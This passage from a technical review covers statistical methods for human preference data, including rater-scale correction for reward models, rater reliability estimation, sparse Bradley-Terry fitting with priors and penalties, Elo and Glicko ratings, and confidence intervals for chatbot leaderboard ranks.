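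The worst results came from changing the language model underneath the reward model. Raj tested this on HelpSteer2, which has ratings of five qualities of each response but doesn't identify the raters, and treated the five qualities as raters. When Raj trained the reward models to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but made it 2.7 times as large with Llama-3-8B and 2.1 times as large with Yi-1.5-34B. It also raised the error by about 60% with two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word.

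The coherence rewards from Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B barely varied between responses. By the variance formula above, this makes slopes very uncertain, but Raj doesn't claim that it caused the failures. When the same models were trained to predict verbosity instead, the gain on coherence returned and the predictions of verbosity got worse. Anyone using PEBS should therefore test it on held-out scores for each new reward model, even if it worked with the last one.

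### Why better scores leave the ordering unchanged

A rising straight line never changes an order. If the reward model puts response A above response B, then $\alpha_j R_A + \beta_j$ is larger than $\alpha_j R_B + \beta_j$ for any positive slope. Raj states this as a proposition: PEBS can't change which of two responses the model predicts a rater will prefer, or which it ranks first in a longer list. The measured pair accuracy, the share of preferences predicted correctly, was 0.6834 with the common line and 0.6834 with PEBS. (One rater in 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, which made no difference to the result.)

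Losses that depend on the size of a score can still improve. The Bradley-Terry penalty on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so the gain came from a minority of raters. Raj links the gain to raters with unusual offsets. This is puzzling, because a rater's offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's, so only the slope should affect the penalty.

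Reinforcement learning uses the size of rewards as well as their order, so Raj also ran a test with one language model and one reward model. With uncorrected rewards, training collapsed once the model's KL divergence from its starting point (a measure of how much its output probabilities had changed) reached 1.0. With corrected rewards, training remained stable, and a judge's reward was 2.16 higher. The confidence interval for this difference excluded zero, but a test on one pair of models can't show how often the correction would prevent a collapse.

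Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on the new labels. For raters whose data was not used in training, pair accuracy rose by 12.9 percentage points with Mistral-7B and 8.8 with Llama-3-8B, though the Llama result comes from a single run. These gains are consistent with the proposition because new labels change what the model learns.

### Estimating how reliable a rater is

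PEBS corrects a careless rater's scale but can't tell that the person was careless. Models of reliability try to do this without an answer key, by checking each rater against the others. The classic one, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has one true answer. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply it to preferences, where the possible answers are A, B and a tie. The probability that the true answer for item *i* is *t* is

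$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is how common answer *t* is overall and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the chance that rater *j* answers *y* when the truth is *t*. Suppose only A and B are possible and equally common. Two raters who are right 60% of the time vote for A, and one who is right 90% of the time votes for B. The odds of A are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1/9, or 0.25, so B is the probable answer despite losing the vote.

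The fitting procedure starts from rough answers, such as majority votes, and estimates each rater's accuracy against them. It then uses those accuracies to recalculate the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. This requires several votes on at least some pairs. If every pair has only one label, each rater agrees perfectly with the starting answers, so the procedure can't tell accurate raters from inaccurate ones.

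Bradley-Terry models can assess raters even when no two people judge the same pair, because they can check a rater's choices against strengths that other comparisons helped to estimate. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, first released in October 2025, give each rater a quality $q_r$ between 0 and 1. The rater makes an informed choice with probability $q_r$ and otherwise flips a coin:

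$$P(r \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{q_r}{1+\exp(-(s_i-s_j))} + \frac{1-q_r}{2}$$

The BBQ method repeatedly estimates the probability that each choice was informed and uses it as that choice's weight. If a rater of quality 0.8 compares two items that are two units apart, choosing the stronger item gets a weight of 0.88 and choosing the weaker one gets 0.49. The rater's new quality estimate is the average of their weights, pulled toward a prior.

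Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters in each dataset thousands of times and counted how often each method's top item matched the top item in a reference ranking. The image data below comes from an image compression contest, where raters said which of two images looked more like the original.

| Dataset | Raters | Right item first, plain Bradley-Terry | Right item first, with rater quality |
|---|---|---|---|
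| Images, raters who passed vision and display checks | 50 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Images, raters with no such screening | 62 | 23.6% | 61.4% |
| Images, both groups | 112 | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| HUMAINE (chatbots) | 1,977 | 97.4% | 98.5% |

Rater quality made the most difference when careless or poorly equipped raters were in the pool. It hardly affected the rest of the ranking: on the combined image data, both methods had a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the reference. Part of the gain may also come from something simpler. In the sensitivity tests, a stronger prior on the items' strengths, with no rater parameter at all, raised the plain method from 77% to over 99% on the combined image data, although its overall rank correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.90. (Two of the three researchers worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation, as they disclose.)

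Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, released in January, describe reliability differently. Their judges are language models, but the same formula could apply to people:

$$P(k \text{ prefers } i \text{ to } j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j))}$$

The parameter $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply judge *k* distinguishes items. When two items are one unit apart, a judge with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 and a rater with a $q$ of 0.5 both pick the stronger one about 62% of the time. At four units, the judge picks it 88% of the time and the rater only 74%, because the rater still guesses on half of the pairs. The model with $\gamma$ therefore suits people who struggle with close calls, while the model with $q$ suits people who sometimes answer without reading the items.

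In simulations with judges of varying quality, 95% confidence intervals from this model contained the true strengths about 95% of the time. Intervals from the plain model contained them less often, and more data reduced coverage further because the intervals narrowed around a biased estimate. In a test on real data with six weak judges and two strong ones, modelling the judges raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. That reference came from fitting the same judge-aware model to all the data, which favours the method. In a more independent comparison, with human votes on 20 Chatbot Arena models, the correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

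### Raters with too few judgments to assess

Both models have trouble with raters who have made few comparisons. BBQ's default prior on rater quality is equivalent to ten comparisons, nine of them informed, so a new rater starts at 0.9. If the rater's first five choices all looked like guesses, the estimate would fall only to 9/15, or 0.6. After 50 such choices it would be 0.15. A pool of people who each click carelessly a few times would therefore keep most of its influence. In tests by Aczel and colleagues, BBQ did no better than the plain model when there were few raters or each gave few comparisons.

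Small counts can cause worse problems without a prior. Crowd-BT, an older method that also estimates rater quality, failed to converge with only one or two raters. Xu and colleagues, whose fit has no prior on *γ*, found that adding judges could make the ranking less accurate when the total number of comparisons was small, because each judge then contributed fewer. With plenty of comparisons, adding judges helped. A project with a small budget may therefore do better with a few raters whom it can assess, although they will represent a narrower range of tastes.

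### Error or minority taste

All of these models score a rater by agreement with a ranking that the other raters largely determine. Suppose 80% of raters like short answers, 20% like long ones, and everyone is perfectly consistent. A model with one strength per item will rank short answers higher, and the minority's choices will match that ranking less often than random guesses would. BBQ gives the minority raters a quality near zero, the same as someone who clicks at random. Xu and colleagues warn that *γ* is "not … a measure of objective correctness", but a low *γ* still reduces a judge's influence.

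*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a reliability parameter like *γ* fall below zero, so that the model reverses the judgments of anyone who consistently disagrees with it. Applied to matters of taste, this would count a dissenting rater's votes for long answers as votes for short ones. The data alone can't determine which side is right, because reversing the signs of all rewards and trust values leaves every probability unchanged. The method picks the right side when most experts are reliable. This approach makes sense in the paper's tests on simulated robots, where the researchers know the true reward.

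The objection is more serious for some tasks than others. Whether a compressed image resembles the original is close to a factual question, and BBQ's largest gains came from such data. The single-truth assumption is harder to defend for safety judgments. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and the model's labels diverged from the raters' vote shares. The study notes that this divergence doesn't make the vote shares correct. PEBS discards less because it corrects each rater's scale without reducing anyone's influence, but it still predicts average behaviour for unusual raters with few scores. Raj recommends checking how it affects minorities.

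Checking raters' consistency with themselves avoids using the majority as the standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, 20% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, another rated a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. This test would usually identify raters who answer at random without failing those with firm minority tastes.

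A person who always picks the longer response without reading either would pass a consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand "helpful" differently from one another would pass too. Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the results in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, and filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters may have thought harder about harm, but the test may also partly select for severity, because people who score nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

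Another approach is to check whether dissenters agree with one another, since shared tastes form a pattern that random errors don't. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Crowd-PrefRL can identify minority viewpoints by comparing users in this way, but in its tests every user labelled every query. Datasets with one label per pair have no such overlap. A project could create some by giving all its raters a small common set of pairs to test agreement, then repeating a few of those pairs later to test each rater's consistency.

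## Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to few comparisons

Overlap matters for items as well as for raters. If two chatbots have never been compared directly but both have been compared with a third, a Bradley-Terry fit can still estimate which is stronger. With few comparisons, though, the items may be too weakly connected for the estimate to be precise, or even finite.

### When the fit has an answer

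Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times item *i* beat item *j*, let $n_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$, and write $\sigma(x)$ for $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of all the observed outcomes, is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left[ w_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j) + w_{ji} \log \sigma(s_j - s_i) \right]$$

At the maximum-likelihood strengths, the slope of this function with respect to every strength is zero, which gives one equation per item:

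$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

The left side is the item's actual number of wins, and the right side is the number predicted by the fitted strengths. An item that wins 15 of 20 comparisons against an opponent fixed at strength 0 therefore gets a strength of ln 3, or 1.10, which corresponds to a 75% expected win rate and puts it 191 Elo points above the opponent. The equations contain only each item's total wins and the number of times it faced each opponent, so beating the strongest opponent and losing to the weakest earns the same score as the reverse.

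These equations don't always have a solution. In 1957 Lester Ford proved that they have a finite, unique solution if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other.

An undefeated item breaks this condition. If it has won 20 of 20 comparisons, its expected wins stay below 20 at any finite strength, so raising its strength always improves the fit. Software may still print a large finite strength for it, but that number depends on when the program stopped searching. The same problem arises for a group of items that has never lost to an item outside it. The condition also fails when the comparison graph splits into pieces with no comparisons between them. Adding 5 to every strength in one piece then leaves the probability of every observed result unchanged, so the data can't determine the gap between the pieces.

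Bad luck of this kind is common at low counts. A model that truly wins 75% of its comparisons has a 5.6% chance of winning all of its first ten. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Theory of Sparse Bradley–Terry Model*, simulated 100 items and counted how often Ford's condition failed:

| Average comparisons per item | All items equal | 400 Elo points from weakest to strongest | 800 points from weakest to strongest |
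|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 96% | over 99% |
| 21 | 0.3% | 7% | 48% |
| 99 (every pair once) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One solution is to drop the items that cause the failure. The same researchers did this with a year of professional tennis results, removing every player who had only won or only lost. On a leaderboard, this rule would remove any undefeated newcomer, whether it was among the best or just lucky.

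Training data is a more extreme case. Fang and colleagues list Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset as having 160,000 comparisons of 320,000 responses, so a typical response appears in only one comparison and the comparison graph splits into a huge number of disconnected pieces. Only a model that computes strengths from text, as reward models do, can use such data. By contrast, a Chatbot Arena dataset in the same list has 136,000 comparisons of 53 models.

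### Why precision depends on the whole graph

When an answer exists, its precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. The information matrix records this curvature. With $p_{ij} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$, its entries are

$$I_{ii} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}), \qquad I_{ij} = -n_{ij}\, p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$$

*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) analyses the model's Fisher information as a weighted graph Laplacian, a matrix that also describes current in a network of resistors. Each compared pair acts as a wire with conductance $n_{ij}p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that $i$ is preferred. With enough data, the variance of an estimated difference in strength is approximately the effective resistance between the two items, which is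 the resistance a meter connected to both would show. Resistances along a chain add up, and each additional route between two items lowers the effective resistance.

For two items of equal strength, *n* direct comparisons give a resistance of 4/*n*. Suppose a project has 400 comparisons to spend on five equally strong items, A to E. It could compare only neighbours in a chain, compare everything with one baseline, or spread the comparisons over all ten pairs:

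| Design | Comparisons per compared pair | Variance for the worst-linked pair | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A–B–C–D–E | 100 | 0.16 | 69 |
| Everything against one baseline | 100 | 0.08 | 49 |
| Ring | 80 | 0.06 | 43 |
| All ten pairs | 40 | 0.04 | 35 |

In the chain, the estimated difference between neighbours has a standard error of 35 points, and the estimate for A against E accumulates the errors of four links. The last design has a standard error of 35 points for every pair, even though any two items are compared directly only 40 times.

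Lopsided comparisons carry less information. If one item wins 90% of the time, a comparison gives 36% as much information about the difference in strength as one between equals, and at 99% it gives only 4% as much. But *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) recalls a principle of electrical networks that adding a comparison anywhere can never raise the resistance between two items.

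They also show that in a well-connected graph, nearly all of the resistance lies close to the two items. If opponents are about equally strong, the variance of the estimated difference is then roughly $4/n_i + 4/n_j$, where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the items' total comparisons. For a newcomer with 100 votes and a leader with 72,099, the difference has a standard error of about 35 points. Another 300 votes on the newcomer would halve this error, while more votes on the leader would hardly reduce it.

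Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that when every compared pair has met many times, the relative error scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, and that no method can do much better. With few comparisons per item, there is a second source of error. For *N* items whose strengths stay within a fixed range, the 2026 bound by Han and colleagues is

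$$|\text{error in } s_i - s_j| \lesssim \sqrt{R_{ij} \log N} + \frac{(\log N)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

up to a constant factor. Here $R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance and $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which is small when few comparisons join one part of the graph to the rest. It can't be much larger than the comparison count of the least-compared item. So the second term can stay large for two items with thousands of comparisons each if their opponents have few.

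For example, suppose models X and Y each face the same thousands of one-off human-written answers, once each. An answer that beats both models or loses to both gets an infinitely high or low strength and stops affecting the fit. Every remaining answer beat one model and lost to the other, so the fit places it exactly midway between them. If the fitted gap between X and Y is $\hat d$, X should then win a share $\sigma(\hat d/2)$ of these remaining comparisons. Its actual share approaches $\sigma(d)$, where *d* is the true gap. The two shares match only if $\hat d = 2d$, so a true gap of 100 Elo points comes out as about 200, and adding more answers doesn't help. Comparing X and Y directly, or comparing each answer several times, would help.

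### How sparse the data can be

Adding items brings in more comparisons but also more strengths to estimate, so the errors may not shrink as a dataset grows. Statisticians call the estimates uniformly consistent if the largest error across all items goes to zero as items are added. In 1999 Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved this property for data in which every pair is compared the same number of times. One comparison per pair is enough, but that means 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 items.

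*Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Yang and Xu, 2012) allows many pairs never to be compared, provided that any two items share a number of opponents that grows in proportion to the number of items. In its example, American football, only 208 of the 496 possible pairs of teams meet in a season. The total number of comparisons still has to grow with the square of the number of items.

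The 2020 paper by Han and colleagues removed that requirement. If each pair is compared with the same probability *p*, the largest error goes to zero as *N* grows, provided *p* is at least $(\log N)^3/N$. No method of this kind could work much below $(\log N)/N$, because the comparison graph then tends to be disconnected. For 1,000 items, the two thresholds correspond to about 330 and 7 comparisons per item. Later proofs, which Fang and colleagues review, lowered the required *p* to a constant multiple of $(\log N)/N$.

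Most of these results assume that all pairs are about equally likely to meet, which is far from true on a leaderboard. In January 2026 the review listed a unified theory for uneven graphs as a fundamental open problem. The bound from October provides much of such a theory. For random designs, it requires only that the *least* likely pair meet with a probability well above $(\log N)^2/N$, and it doesn't limit how often other pairs meet. Like the earlier results, it assumes the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the outcomes don't influence which pairs meet.

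These theorems describe what happens as *N* grows without limit, but the errors can still be large at realistic sizes. In the 2020 simulations, with 1,000 equal items and about 330 comparisons per item, the largest error in $e^s$ averaged 48%. For an overestimated item, a 48% error is about 68 Elo points. Every simulated dataset with about 7 comparisons per item failed Ford's condition.

### Penalties and priors

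Most remedies for sparse data add a term to the log-likelihood that makes extreme strengths costly. The ridge penalty subtracts the sum of squared strengths, multiplied by a constant:

$$\ell(s) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Like the penalty in Community Notes, this penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, here with variance $1/\lambda$. It makes the estimates finite and unique in every case. For each item, actual wins now equal expected wins plus $\lambda s_i$. In the electrical picture, the penalty connects every item to a common point at strength 0 with a wire of conductance $\lambda$. A prior variance of 1 therefore has the same effect as four comparisons against an average opponent, and a variance of 4 has the same effect as one.

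The penalty also gives an answer when the graph is in separate pieces, but it forces the average strength in each piece to be 0, as adding up the equations within a piece shows. If one piece held only models from 2024 and the other only models from 2026, the fit would rate the two years equally good on average, even though no models from different years had been compared.

François Caron and Arnaud Doucet proposed a Gamma prior in 2012. They worked with $\gamma_i = e^{s_i}$ and a prior density proportional to $\gamma^{a-1}e^{-b\gamma}$. Their procedure repeats this update until the values settle:

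$$\gamma_i \leftarrow \frac{a - 1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}{b + \sum_j n_{ij}/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)}$$

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is Zermelo's 1929 maximum likelihood algorithm. If an item has no wins, its strength falls to minus infinity unless *a* > 1. In a full ranking, *b* only rescales every *γ*, so only the choice of *a* matters.

A third option is to add imaginary comparisons. *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) describes giving every item *η* wins and *η* losses against a fictitious opponent at strength 0. This works like the pseudo-counts for approval rates. One earlier rating system used *η* = ½. Setting *η* = 1 assumes that every win rate against the fictitious opponent is equally likely.

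Whelan judged priors by four criteria. A prior should treat all items alike, treat wins and losses symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution, and stay the same for the remaining items when one is removed. The normal prior and the fictitious opponent meet all four. The Dirichlet prior, which results from giving each *γ* an independent Gamma prior and then dividing by their total, does not treat wins and losses symmetrically. Adding an imaginary win each way between every pair of items fails the last criterion, because the number of imaginary comparisons per item grows with the number of items. On a leaderboard of 427 models, each would receive 852 imaginary comparisons, which would far outweigh a new model's first hundred real ones.

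David Firth's bias reduction, from 1993, has no constant to choose. It adds half the logarithm of the information matrix's determinant (after fixing the zero point):

$$\ell(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log \det I(s)$$

The determinant shrinks toward zero as strengths become extreme, so the penalty keeps them finite. For a single item facing a fixed opponent, the penalty is the same as adding half a win and half a loss. With more items, the penalty depends on which items were compared. It can't connect separate parts of the comparison graph, because the determinant of a disconnected graph is zero for any strengths.

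The choice among these methods matters most for perfect records. Here are the estimates, in Elo points, for an item that faces one opponent fixed at strength 0:

| Method | Wins 2 of 2 | Wins 20 of 20 | Wins 15 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite | 191 |
| Normal prior, variance 1 | 117 | 370 | 152 |
| Normal prior, variance 4 | 257 | 553 | 179 |
| Gamma prior, *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | 95 | 264 | 138 |
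| Fictitious opponent, *η* = 1 | 191 | 529 | 170 |
| Fictitious opponent, *η* = ½, or Firth | 280 | 645 | 180 |

Estimates under different priors can differ more after twenty straight wins than after two, because the wins show that the item is strong but don't limit how strong it could be. With five losses in the record, the data do set a limit, and the estimates under the two normal priors differ by 27 points instead of 183. The Gamma prior is also asymmetric, since two wins raise the rating by 95 points but two losses lower it by 153.

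### Letting the data choose the penalty

The usual way to choose *λ* automatically is cross-validation, which refits the model with different values and keeps the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) presents a method that needs no refitting. It uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the logistic curve with the normal one and gives very similar results.

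The idea is to look at two comparisons that share an item. If all items are equally strong, winning one comparison says nothing about the next, so the shared item should get the same result in both about half the time. The more strengths vary, the more often the results match. Let *c* be the number of couples with matching results and *d* the number without. Then

$$\hat\tau = \frac{c-d}{c+d}, \qquad \hat\lambda = \frac{1 - 2\sin(\pi\hat\tau/2)}{\sin(\pi\hat\tau/2)}$$

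If 600 of 1,000 couples match, $\hat\tau$ is 0.2 and $\hat\lambda$ is 1.24. That implies a standard deviation of 0.90 between items, and an item one standard deviation above average would beat an average one 82% of the time. For sparse data, Varin and Firth add one matching and one non-matching couple per item, which strengthens the penalty.

The method was tested on simulated tournaments of 20, 40 and 60 items. With 20 items and little training data, maximum likelihood predicted the remaining results worse than a forecast that treated all items as equal. Firth's correction predicted much better than maximum likelihood but was still sometimes worse than that forecast. The tuned ridge penalty predicted best throughout, and its results were almost the same as those from cross-validation. It also predicted well when a few items were far stronger or weaker than expected under the normal prior.

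Those tournaments gave every item about the same number of comparisons. When the counts are uneven, an item with 1,000 comparisons contributes 499,500 couples to the formula and one with 10 contributes 45, so the penalty will mostly reflect how much the items with the most comparisons differ. If newcomers vary more in strength than established models do, the penalty will shrink their estimated strengths too much.

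### Updating one comparison at a time

Elo and Glicko, two rating systems from chess, don't fit all the data at once. After each comparison, Elo changes an item's rating by

$$K \times (\text{result} - \text{expected result})$$

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With the common setting of *K* = 32, an item that starts level with a fixed opponent gains 16 points for its first win and 15 for its second. It reaches 31 points after two wins and about 218 after twenty. The starting rating thus works like a prior, but one that the system gradually forgets. Against equal opponents its influence halves about every 15 comparisons.

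An Elo rating never settles because old results fade as new ones arrive. With *K* = 32 and equal opponents, it still fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points after a million comparisons. A *K* of 4 reduces this to about 19 points but makes a newcomer's rating move much more slowly. Arena has described both a batch fit with a penalty and an online version of this kind, and notes that the online score's failure to converge is both a benefit and a drawback. The score can follow a model whose strength changes, but it won't reach the true value for one whose strength stays the same.

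Glicko adds a rating deviation *D* for each item, which measures how uncertain its rating is. When the opponents' ratings are known exactly, the change in rating is

$$\frac{q}{1/D^2 + 1/d^2} \sum (\text{result} - \text{expected result}), \qquad \frac{1}{d^2} = q^2 \sum p(1-p)$$

with *q* = ln 10/400. Uncertain items therefore move further, and *D* shrinks as comparisons come in. New players usually start with a deviation of 350 points, or about 2 units of strength, so Glicko approximates a normal prior with a variance of 4. Two wins in one batch raise the rating by 233 points, close to the 257 from the full calculation, and leave a deviation of about 200.

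*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared these systems on human votes. It also tested a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move between models, usually toward the winner of a comparison. The Chatbot Arena data had 57 models with 954 to 30,416 comparisons each, and the SLAM data had 11 models with 501 to 529 each. One test checked whether the rankings kept the right order for every set of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third in most comparisons. Another measured how well the ratings predicted the number of wins in held-out comparisons, using F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

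| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo despite its high F1 score, because its rankings depended on *K* and stayed unstable even after averaging over more than 1,000 orderings of the data. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for other datasets, including small, uneven ones.

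There is little evidence for this advice when data is scarce. Even the least-compared Arena model had 954 comparisons, and neither dataset was both small and uneven. Bradley-Terry's lower F1 score on Arena is more likely to come from errors in how it divides each model's wins among opponents, which a single strength per model may describe badly, than from rare events, the cause Daynauth and colleagues give. They cite a version of GPT-4 with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, but nearly 4,000 losses are not rare, and maximum likelihood matches each model's total wins in the training data exactly. Glicko's cautious ratings for newcomers are useful, but a Bradley-Terry fit with a normal prior is also cautious about newcomers, and its result doesn't depend on the order of the votes.

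### Confidence intervals for scores

The standard 95% interval for a difference in strength is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For large, evenly connected graphs, researchers often use a shortcut for the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{I_{ii}} + \frac{1}{I_{jj}}}$$

This counts only the comparisons that involve one of the two items. In the five-item chain, it gives a variance of 0.08 for A against E, whereas the full network gives 0.16. A 95% interval based on the smaller variance would contain the true difference only about 83% of the time.

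When a finite fit exists, such intervals can work surprisingly well at low counts. In the 2020 simulations by Han and colleagues, with 100 equally strong items and about 10 comparisons per item, only 30% of the datasets had a finite fit, but the intervals contained the true value in about 93% of those.

More comparisons don't guarantee a good interval if they fall on the wrong items. In the example of X and Y, the interval narrows around twice the true gap as one-off answers accumulate. The 2026 theory requires the random error in the estimated difference between two items to be large relative to the bias from the rest of the graph, a condition that can hold for one pair and fail for another.

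Bootstrapping refits the model to random resamples of the comparisons. An item with two wins and no losses is undefeated in every resample that contains it, so the bootstrap can't account for the possibility that it might have lost. A model with a prior can. With a prior variance of 1, the item's estimate of 117 points has a standard deviation of about 144, which gives an approximate interval from −166 to 400. Much of that interval's width comes from the prior, and a different prior would change it.

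### Confidence intervals for ranks

Intervals for separate scores don't translate directly into intervals for ranks. Suppose two independent scores are 30 points apart and each has a standard error of 10. Their 95% intervals overlap, but the standard error of the difference is only about 14, so the difference is significant at the 5% level. Testing every pair at that level, however, can produce false differences. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and on average about two would appear to differ.

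Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, build rank intervals from the differences between models' scores. They simulate the largest standardised error across the pairs of interest and use its 95th percentile in place of 1.96. For ten models with equally precise, independent scores, that value is about 3.2. A model's best possible rank is then one more than the number of models clearly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly below it. If two of ten models are clearly better and three are clearly worse, the model ranks between third and seventh.

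Avelar Menendez and colleagues applied the method to ten models from 2025, using about 140,000 Arena comparisons and letting each model's strength vary with the type of prompt. Each interval below covers a single model's rank:

| Type of prompt | Top-ranked model | 95% interval for its rank |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen-Max | 1 to 4 |
| Creative writing | DeepSeek-R1 | 1 to 7 |
| Maths | Qwen-Max | 1 to 7 |
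| Specificity | Grok-4 | 1 |

The total number of comparisons was large, but the model estimated a baseline and ten category effects for each chatbot, so each estimate rested on much less data. For creative writing, the estimates were too imprecise to determine whether the top-ranked chatbot was really first or seventh.

The guarantee behind these intervals holds as comparisons accumulate for a fixed set of models whose comparison graph is connected. When a new model has only a handful of votes, the estimated differences between it and other models may be too unreliable to use, and so may their standard errors. A leaderboard can list such a model as unranked, or use a prior and show the wide range of ranks that remain plausible.

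## When unequal comparison counts change the ranking itself

A new model's range of plausible ranks narrows as votes come in, because sampling error shrinks. But more votes don't reduce the error from misspecification, a mismatch between the Bradley-Terry model and how people choose. The fitted strengths are then a compromise between the contradictory results of different pairs, and the pairs with the most comparisons have the most influence.

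### One cycle, three possible winners

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If a third of people rank the items A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then each item beats the next one in the cycle 67% of the time. No set of strengths can reproduce a cycle, since each item would have to be stronger than the next.

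Maximum likelihood gives these strengths for the 60% cycle, in Elo points around an average of 0:

| Comparisons A–B | Comparisons B–C | Comparisons C–A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | +30 | −30 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −30 | 0 | +30 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −70 | +70 |

With equal counts, every item wins half of its comparisons and all three tie. In the second row, five-sixths of the comparisons are between A and B, so the fit nearly matches that pair's results but fits the other two pairs poorly. It predicts that A beats C 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. Concentrating comparisons on a different pair produces a different winner. If A and B meet only twice as often as the other pairs, A still leads B by 28 points.

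The 60-point gap in the second row has a standard error of about 11 points, so it would pass any ordinary significance test. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the standard error falls to about 1 point and the gap is still 60. With unlimited data, the strengths satisfy

$$\sum_j \pi_{ij}\,\big[P_{ij} - \sigma(s_i - s_j)\big] = 0 \quad \text{for every item } i$$

where $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that are between *i* and *j*, and $P_{ij}$ is how often *i* truly beats *j*. If the model is right, some set of strengths makes every bracket zero, and the shares don't matter. If it is wrong, the same preferences can produce different rankings under different ways of choosing pairs, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, point out.

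### How wrong the model is in practice

Real leaderboards seem to depart from the Bradley-Terry model more mildly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the model in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. For two versions of the same language model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The factor was 1.26 for different sizes of one model generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. One likely reason is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ.

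For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. These rates correspond to gaps of about 105 and 73 Elo points. A model fit to both direct and indirect results will estimate a gap between these two values, depending largely on how often the site pairs the two models.

The leaderboard order changed little when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points or three places, mainly because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Statistical models that allow for cycles predicted held-out votes hardly better than Bradley-Terry, so strong cycles like the one above are probably rare on Arena.

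The error matters more to a lab that wants to know whether its new version beats the old one. In the researchers' simulations, estimating the win rate between two such models from votes against other opponents gave an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two models gave a typical error of 3 points, and that error would keep shrinking with more votes.

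### Giving every pair the same weight

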